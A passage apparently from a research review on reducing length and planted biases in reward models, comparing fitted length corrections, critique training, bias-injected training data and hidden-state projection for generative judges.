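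Corrections also do little to help a reward model recognize errors. The fitted length term left normal accuracy on RM-Bench about the same or slightly lower, whereas rewarding good critiques in EnGRICH improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks. Corrections and critique training could therefore complement each other.

The training experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to testing both approaches on the same data. Adding wrong answers with planted biases lowered the bias sensitivity rate much more than imitating GPT-4o's reasoning did. Scalar models trained on these answers without any rationales ended with about the same rate as the generative judge.

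Developers could also try removing a length direction from a generative reward model. The model's choice between two verdicts depends on the final hidden state in much the same way as a scalar score does, so the same projection would apply. But if the model has already written that the longer answer is "more thorough", correcting the hidden state only at the verdict may not remove the bias, and the correction would also have to cover the rationale.
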